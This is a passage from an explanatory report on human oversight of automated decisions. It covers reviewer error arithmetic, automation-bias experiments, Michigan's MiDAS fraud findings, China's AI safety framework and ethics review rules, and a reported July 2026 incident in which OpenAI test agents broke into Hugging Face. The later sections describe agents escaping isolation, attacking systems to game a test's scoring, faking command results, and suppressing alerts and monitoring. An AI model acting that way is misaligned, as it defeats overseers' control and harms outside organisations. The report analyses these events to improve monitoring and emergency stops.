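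| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The reviewer described above | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| The reviewer catches every error | 20 | 49 | 49 |
| The reviewer wrongly reverses only 1% | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| The reviewer sees only 100 doubtful cases, which contain 15 of the errors | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| A second person checks each reversal, and upholds 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones | 10 | 5 | 15 |

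Even a reviewer who caught every error would make things worse if they also reversed 5 percent of the correct decisions. The second check takes comparatively little work because it covers only the 61 cases the first reviewer wanted to change.

The same reviewer would reduce errors if the software were wrong more than about 7.7 percent of the time. If it got 150 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, for example, review would bring the number of wrong decisions down to about 103.

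These sums treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all findings of fraud, so that the reviewer clears 12 innocent people and 49 guilty ones. The review is still worth having if a false accusation is more than about four times as bad as a missed fraud.

### What experiments have found

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with the research then available and concluded that people could not reliably do what any of them called for. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the real rate. Explanations of an algorithm's output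 sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Some of the guidance Green collected treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. That test can favor a worse reviewer. In the worked example, the reviewer overrules 61 decisions and looks independent, but 49 of those reversals are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would overrule only 20, and so might seem to be approving the algorithm's decisions without judging them.

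The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran a large experiment on hiring and lending, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. They trained software to predict the results. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

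Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the group using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group was as likely to follow its system's advice as the other group was to follow the fair system's. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic system, which also produced discrimination against Italian applicants.

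Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the software graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. So people can reject a system's advice too often and still be influenced enough by its bias to change who gets the job.

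The setting was artificial, with a few euros at stake and six facts about each applicant. The researchers also did not test the software on a separate group of people, so its advice may look better in the study than it would with new applicants. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave more practical reasons for not acting as a check on discrimination. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

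Extra work and time pressure can also make people rely more on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical professionals in pathology, time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice. Participants who reported more experience relied on the advice less, although relying on it less can also lead people to ignore good advice.

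*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of training.

Some of the more negative findings about human overseers may depend on who took part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who have a reason to finish quickly, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four that found no automation bias all tested specialists on tasks that suited their work. Their results apply better to a hospital than to a benefits office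 where staff must clear a case every 40 seconds.

Specialists can also do better with AI without improving on what the AI achieves alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave a first or a second opinion, but again the doctor and the AI together were not automatically better than the AI alone. Comparing doctors with and without the software helps a hospital decide whether to buy it, but judging oversight requires comparing the software's results with and without a doctor checking them.

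### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan has published error rates for software decisions with and without staff involvement, but they are easy to misread. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud and start collecting penalties. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees.

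When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within 10 or 14 days received a finding of intentional fraud. So did people who ticked certain answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead anyone. They had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

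| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings later reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure, 93 percent, comes from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) repeated it when the state's plan to use AI on food-aid cases reminded people of MiDAS.

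The error rate was lower by almost half in the cases investigators saw, but they may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency did not choose those cases at random. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). So someone who had moved house and never received the questionnaire was probably more likely to end up in the group handled by the computer alone.

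That difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, for illustration, that MiDAS was wrong about 90 percent of the people who never replied and 40 percent of those who did. If non-repliers made up 90 percent of the computer's cases and 8 percent of the investigators' cases, the error rates would be 85 percent for the computer's cases and 44 percent for the investigators' cases, even if the investigators had corrected nothing.

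It is also unclear how much the staff contributed. They could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the computer. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings, but the system's records showed automatic changes within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that an investigator overlooked something. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had not been entitled to the money but had not intended fraud. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals as of about halfway through the review of the staff cases. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as the invented benefits office averaged them over a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.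 An investigator who applied it was following policy, so the problem could be fixed only by changing the policy. In another 15 percent, reviewers had reached the claimant and learned something new.

The agency would have had to send flagged cases to investigators at random and judge every result by the same standard to measure how much the investigators added. Its published figures are still evidence against this kind of oversight, because the review overturned nearly 10,000 fraud findings that had gone to an investigator.

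### Blame without power

Some people at the agency did see problems. The head of its policy unit testified to recommending against the fraud rules, but the advice "went unheeded", according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The manager in charge of collecting overpayments had no power to stop collection, and when callers asked about a finding or an appeal, the collection staff had to tell them to hang up and call customer service. Automatic fraud findings continued until staff warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often and the agency's director ordered them switched off. MiDAS had been running for 22 months by then. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 falsely accused people later won a $20 million settlement.

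Green's most serious objection to oversight policies is that they shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the front-line staff who use it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. The investigators could have done better, but they had not chosen to buy the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

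Green would require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. This puts the burden on the people who can decide against using the algorithm. It would also delay useful systems, and the evidence can be hard to get before anyone has used the system on real cases.

The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support. A bank would be breaking the law if its reviewers had no power to reverse a refusal. If they had that power but only 40 seconds to decide, the bank might be able to argue that it had complied.

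### Making review worth having

With selective review, a reviewer who sees 100 doubtful cases instead of all 1,000 can spend ten times as long on each. But the software has to identify the doubtful cases, and it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. In the example, 5 of the 20 errors are among the 900 cases nobody looks at, so the bank should also review a random sample of those.

Green notes that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, so training helps less than its popularity suggests. A more promising method is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. This takes longer, which is another reason to send them fewer cases.

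How easy it should be to overrule software depends on how accurate the software is. A consultant on the MiDAS project proposed that an examiner review each recommended decision and need a manager's approval only to disagree. Because the software was wrong most of the time, this rule would have made the right decision harder to reach in most cases, and the labelling experiment suggests that many examiners would have accepted the recommendation to avoid the extra step. But in the worked example, where the software is right 98 percent of the time, a second check on reversals reduces the errors from 57 to 15.

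A deployer can find out which situation it is in by testing the reviewer and the software together. It could mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload over several months, so that reviewers do not start to expect errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 percent. The test also needs correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. Out of 300 correct decisions, a reviewer with the 5 percent false reversal rate would overturn about 15, and one at the break-even rate about 4. Reviewers should see their own results. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

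A test that counts only the bad decisions a reviewer stops will overrate cautious reviewers. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment on human checkpoints in AI-assisted social science, had three experts assess 280 runs without knowing which set-up had produced each one. The experiment counted it as a success when the human in charge refused to approve a study because of a design flaw. That makes sense when the aim is to keep unreliable research from being published. In lending or hiring, however, wrongly stopping a case denies someone a loan or a job, so the tester has to count those errors too.

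Some cases have no agreed right answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that scores video interviews from 0 to 100 and may rate applicants below their real suitability. As in New York, the employer cannot check whether this happened to the people it rejects. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that an overseer protecting applicants' rights should apply EU discrimination law, which relies heavily on context, rather than the provider's statistical measure of fairness. The employer could ask several employment lawyers to judge the test cases independently beforehand. Where the lawyers disagree, the employer should not mark a reviewer wrong for disagreeing with the software.

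## China's safety framework and ethics review: matching controls to risks

The EU AI Act largely leaves each provider to work out which risks its overseers should watch for. Chinese policy is more explicit, with officials and experts listing the risks and pairing them with controls. The main list, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary and has gone through three versions since 2024. A separate set of ethics review rules, in force since March 2026, binds companies and universities that develop AI. The emergency stops are in the voluntary framework, while the binding rules mostly require a committee to check that developers have suitable safeguards and plans.

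### The risks in Framework 2.0

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), both bodies come under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei also took part.

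The framework covers nearly thirty risks in three categories, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a flawed algorithm. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks, a category added in version 2.0, are the wider effects of mass adoption, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies.

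Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A model that controls a city's water pumps would get a higher grade than the same model suggesting a library's opening hours. The framework calls for regulators to adapt the grades to their own sectors.

The framework's technical measures address particular risks, for example by changing a model's training data. Its governance measures are broader policy tools, such as a national system for assessing AI safety.

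### From three risks to their controls

Sheehan and Singer quote enough of the framework to follow three risks through to a control.

| Risk | Proposed control | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | Keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data | The model's developer |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Human control at critical stages, plus "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations | The developer builds the controls and the deployer uses them |
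| A flaw in an open-source model spreads to products built on it | Stronger assessment of how such flaws spread | Unclear: the original developer, the companies that build on the model, or an outside tester |

The last column is an inference from the type of control. Version 1.0 of the framework had separate guidelines for each kind of organisation, but version 2.0 replaced them with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. The new structure fits how companies build products, but it makes responsibility harder to trace when several companies share a stage.

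The weapons control does not fully match the risk it is paired with. The drafters were worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while answering. Even if a developer removed every dangerous document from the training data, the system could still find one online. Preventing this would require another control, such as a filter on what the system retrieves.

For loss of control, the first principle in the framework's appendix on trustworthy AI is that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". A circuit breaker can act automatically, while one-click control needs someone to notice the problem and click. The framework's phrase "extreme situations" is too vague to serve as a trigger, so a company running AI agents would have to define it in measurable terms, such as an agent contacting more than 20 unapproved computers in a minute.

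The open-source control could reveal a flaw but would not correct it. Once other companies have downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies. Sheehan and Singer call the control "unsatisfying", though they also describe the document as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from models that anyone can download.

### How guidance can turn into obligations

Version 2.0 is guidance, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among non-binding initiatives. Parts of it may become binding through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement that version. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

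TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It keeps the three risk categories and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI is showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will move beyond human control. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

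This version is voluntary too. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still judge companies against it. Courts might do the same. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software. A victim therefore has to show more than the harm, and a company that ignored a well-known safety guideline could look careless. No such ruling has been reported yet.

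### Who must seek ethics review

The ethics review rules are binding, although the government labels them a trial. They cover AI research and development carried out in China if it could raise ethical problems for people's lives, health or dignity, for the environment, for public order or for sustainable development. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation. The official text, reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), gives the issue date as 20 March 2026, and the rules took effect that day.

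Companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions that do AI work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI, ethics and law. The head of a project applies to this committee for review or, if the organisation lacks a suitable one, to an outside service centre. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a project is risky enough to need review.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a second review.

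Three kinds of project also need a second opinion from outside experts:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks

A provincial authority or national ministry convenes the experts, who have another 30 days to check the committee's opinion. The committee then makes the final decision based on their advice. China's general rules on science ethics had required expert review for similar AI projects since 2023, and the 2026 rules added criteria and procedures written for AI.

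Projects that already face registration, filing or approval under other AI rules are exempt if that process checks ethics. This exemption could cover many projects in the second group. Recommendation services that can sway opinion or mobilise people must already file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, according to the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

### What the committee examines

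Suppose a company is developing software that decides which hospital patients get the next intensive care bed. The software is highly autonomous and affects people's health, so the project needs both reviews.

Under "controllability and trustworthiness", the committee would examine whether the software can handle disruptions, such as a monitor that stops sending data. It would also check whether users can control and guide the system and intervene in its operation, in this case whether a doctor can change the order of patients. The company needs plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies, such as an overnight fault in the ranking.

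The committee reviews logs under a separate heading, accountability, checking whether they contain "sufficient information" on the data, algorithms, models and systems to trace the whole process. The rules set no retention period for logs, whereas the EU AI Act sets a general minimum of six months.

None of these criteria includes a stop button. The committee can suspend or terminate the project, but someone still needs a technical means of stopping software that is already running. The committee also has to learn of the problem, either from the project head, who must report changes in ethical risk, or through a follow-up review, which it normally carries out at least every 12 months, or every 6 months for projects that needed outside experts. If the bed-allocation software began to rank elderly patients too low just after a review, and nobody reported it, the committee might not look again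 for half a year.

The rules also contain an emergency procedure to speed up approval. In a public emergency such as an epidemic, a committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours.

For violations, the rules refer to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, and set no fines of their own. Any penalty for skipping a follow-up review would therefore depend on whether one of those laws covers it.

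### What the method can and cannot find

Matching risks to controls is an easy way to find gaps. The table above has only three rows, but it shows one control with no clear owner and another that covers only part of its risk. Matching can also help divide up the work, since each row needs a named owner.

Lists of AI risks are hard to compare because they are organised differently. The Chinese framework sorts risks by where they come from, while some AI companies sort them by what a model can do (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, also find existing classifications fragmented. They propose a standard card for each risk, which AI and human experts use to analyse real incidents, and a scoring system that sorts risks into high, medium and low. The scores would help a company decide which risks to work on first, but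 they would not show whether a control works because they describe only the risk.

If a company lists "one-click stop" as its control for "loss of control", the entry doesn't show whether the stop has been tested or whether it passed. Even if the stop works in 20 out of 20 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row, in tests that resemble a real emergency.

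A table can also make a company look better protected than it is, because the controls in ten rows might all depend on the same event log, and one logging fault would weaken all ten. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Communist Party's Central Party School, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that work on AI risk concentrates too much on processes and results. Weng's proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy (spare capacity or a backup in case one part fails).

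Risks missing from the list are a harder problem. Wen dates the shift from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks to the end of 2025, but agents got their own risk framework only about nine months later, in September 2026. Yearly updates are fast for government documents but still slow for AI. The ethics rules handle unlisted risks slightly better, because project heads must report changes in ethical risk, listed or not.

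### Early evidence on implementation

The ministry ran a pilot of the ethics review system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Provinces nominated one or two cities each, and the ministry monitored progress monthly, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Cities that do well can receive recognition and funding, which gives them a reason to report success. The most useful results would be how many projects committees refused, sent back or suspended, and why. A low number could mean developers prepared well or that committees approved projects with little scrutiny.

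Wu Qi, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, told Yicai Global that the rules aim to turn principles into institutional oversight from start to finish (*China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, was more cautious about AI safety in general. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026) described defences as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult. In February, CAICT added loss of control and deception to its own safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

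Concordia AI, which tracks AI safety in China, also tests advanced models. Its results for the first quarter of 2026, announced in its publication *AI Safety in China*, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. These results do not measure the effect of the Chinese framework, but they are a reason not to assume that the framework's entry on loss of control has solved the problem.

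Chinese experts also differ on how urgent that problem is. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from human-level general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

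### Control by the operator and control by the state

China's AI ethics norms have made being "controllable and trustworthy" a basic requirement since 2021 (Ministry of Science and Technology, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, 2021). The controllability test in the 2026 rules uses "controllable" in a fairly technical sense, to mean that the system is robust and its users can intervene.

Other parts of the same rules address the state's control over society. Public order is one of the grounds for review, and outside experts must review systems that can sway opinion, even if their operators can stop them instantly. In introducing its translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the committees' task as confirming that technology neither endangers lives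 nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". Sheehan and Singer see the same concern in the framework. They write that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because it would then escape the party's control too.

A system can be subject to one of these kinds of control without the other. A chatbot that criticises the government but shuts down on command is under its operator's control and still unacceptable to the state. An agent that ignores a stop command is outside its operator's control, even if it avoids every banned topic. The state can order the company to withdraw that agent, but the order achieves nothing until the company finds a way to stop the agent.

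## The July 2026 OpenAI break-in: what records and emergency response achieved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online and attacked the platform to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI could have stopped the test, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, but it didn't begin shutting the test down until six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

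### Warnings in May, June and July

In late May an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, did not know about the board or its significance.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found agents passing messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

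The agents' activity overloaded that service on 4 July, and it went down. The next day, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

These near misses could have caused serious harm. OpenAI repaired the service without removing a main reason for the attacks on it. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board in July. Counting messages by task in June might have revealed the pattern. Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2011, when it fixed one fault without asking what else could send erroneous orders.

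### Who stopped the agents

| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 July | Agents first extract secret data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
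| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on its internal systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face needed about two and a half days to stop the intrusion, much of it over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security signals spotted the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Several of the company's tools had picked up signs of trouble, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on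 any day of the week. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets related to hacking tests.

OpenAI learned of the break-in almost by accident. After the alert on 19 July, its investigators discovered stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the platform to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because someone had used them in the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

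The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained control of the machines that ran the software service.

Shutting down the research model took longer still. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. A kill switch can stop only the copies its operators know about, so a company also needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running.

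### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs its staff recovered from an outside server the agents had taken over. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had collected, so the investigators had to work out how to decode the rest.

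Hugging Face also needed AI to get through so many records. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A company's emergency plan should therefore name an analysis tool that staff have already tried on this kind of material.

Hugging Face's logs showed what the agents had done. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and let three outside researchers read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

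They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the records covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also changed the explanation for the break-in. Hugging Face had believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI had said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many thought their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

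The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate the times and check their method against 20 known exact times. They could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 percent contained at least one faked result, where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the fakes they found were small tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

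OpenAI also limited what the researchers could investigate. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not assess the company's safeguards or its response, so METR's findings do not settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

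### Keeping the records out of an agent's reach

The record of the message board came from the same software service that the agents had attacked. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough access that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think serious tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors and scoring programs read. This can be consistent with the faked results in the transcripts, because if an agent interferes with the tool that reports a result, an intact log will contain a false result. Investigators therefore need a second record from another source, such as the network or the affected organisation. Hugging Face's logs served this purpose in July.

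Sending a fingerprint of the log to an outside party once an hour may be enough for a bank's loan records, but agents work much faster. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of 320 an hour, so an hourly fingerprint could leave hundreds of entries open to change. The system should instead copy each entry immediately to a separate place where the agents have no account and cannot find anyone else's password.

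Monitors need the same protection. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A monitor that agents can disable may fail in the cases it is meant to catch, and operators could mistake the lack of alerts for normal operation. One remedy is to have the monitor send a signal every minute to a separate controller, which stops the agents after three missed signals, so that disabling the monitor would end the test.

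The need for separation also applies to the people and programs that investigate afterwards. Because the transcripts were long, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying but doubted they would have noticed if it had been.

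### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

OpenAI already had monitors, programs that read its agents' reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this type of behaviour, so they may do less well on a new type.

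The change to what triggers a pause may matter more. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, but staff let the test continue because they did not think the alert was serious enough to stop it. If an alert like that counted as one of the most severe, staff would now have to pause the test even if they doubted the danger.

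The rule could also have helped on 19 July if OpenAI had applied it to its security tool as well as to the programs that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes to decide, staff would have had to pause the test by about 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

Pausing a large test causes delays and costs money, so staff may come under pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe. OpenAI said in August that it was still writing the framework that defines the severity levels. It was also developing tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. These tools would reduce reliance on a tired person making the right decision at night.

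The response also disrupted the company's own work. The company paused a major form of training on its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

### The Medicare and Anthropic incidents

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that the Australian government was not told until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Until a victim is told of a breach, it cannot check what the agent saw, change passwords or warn the people whose data it holds.

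Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the test to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

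Anthropic could have caught the set-up mistake by checking before each run whether the test machine could reach an outside address. OpenAI's test would probably have passed that check, because its agents had no direct internet access when they started. That test also needed monitoring during the run.

### What the reporting laws would have covered

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first US law to regulate frontier AI developers. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois allow 72 hours, but The Paypers' *New York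 RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for both, so neither covered these events.

California's law was in force but defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and in doing so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

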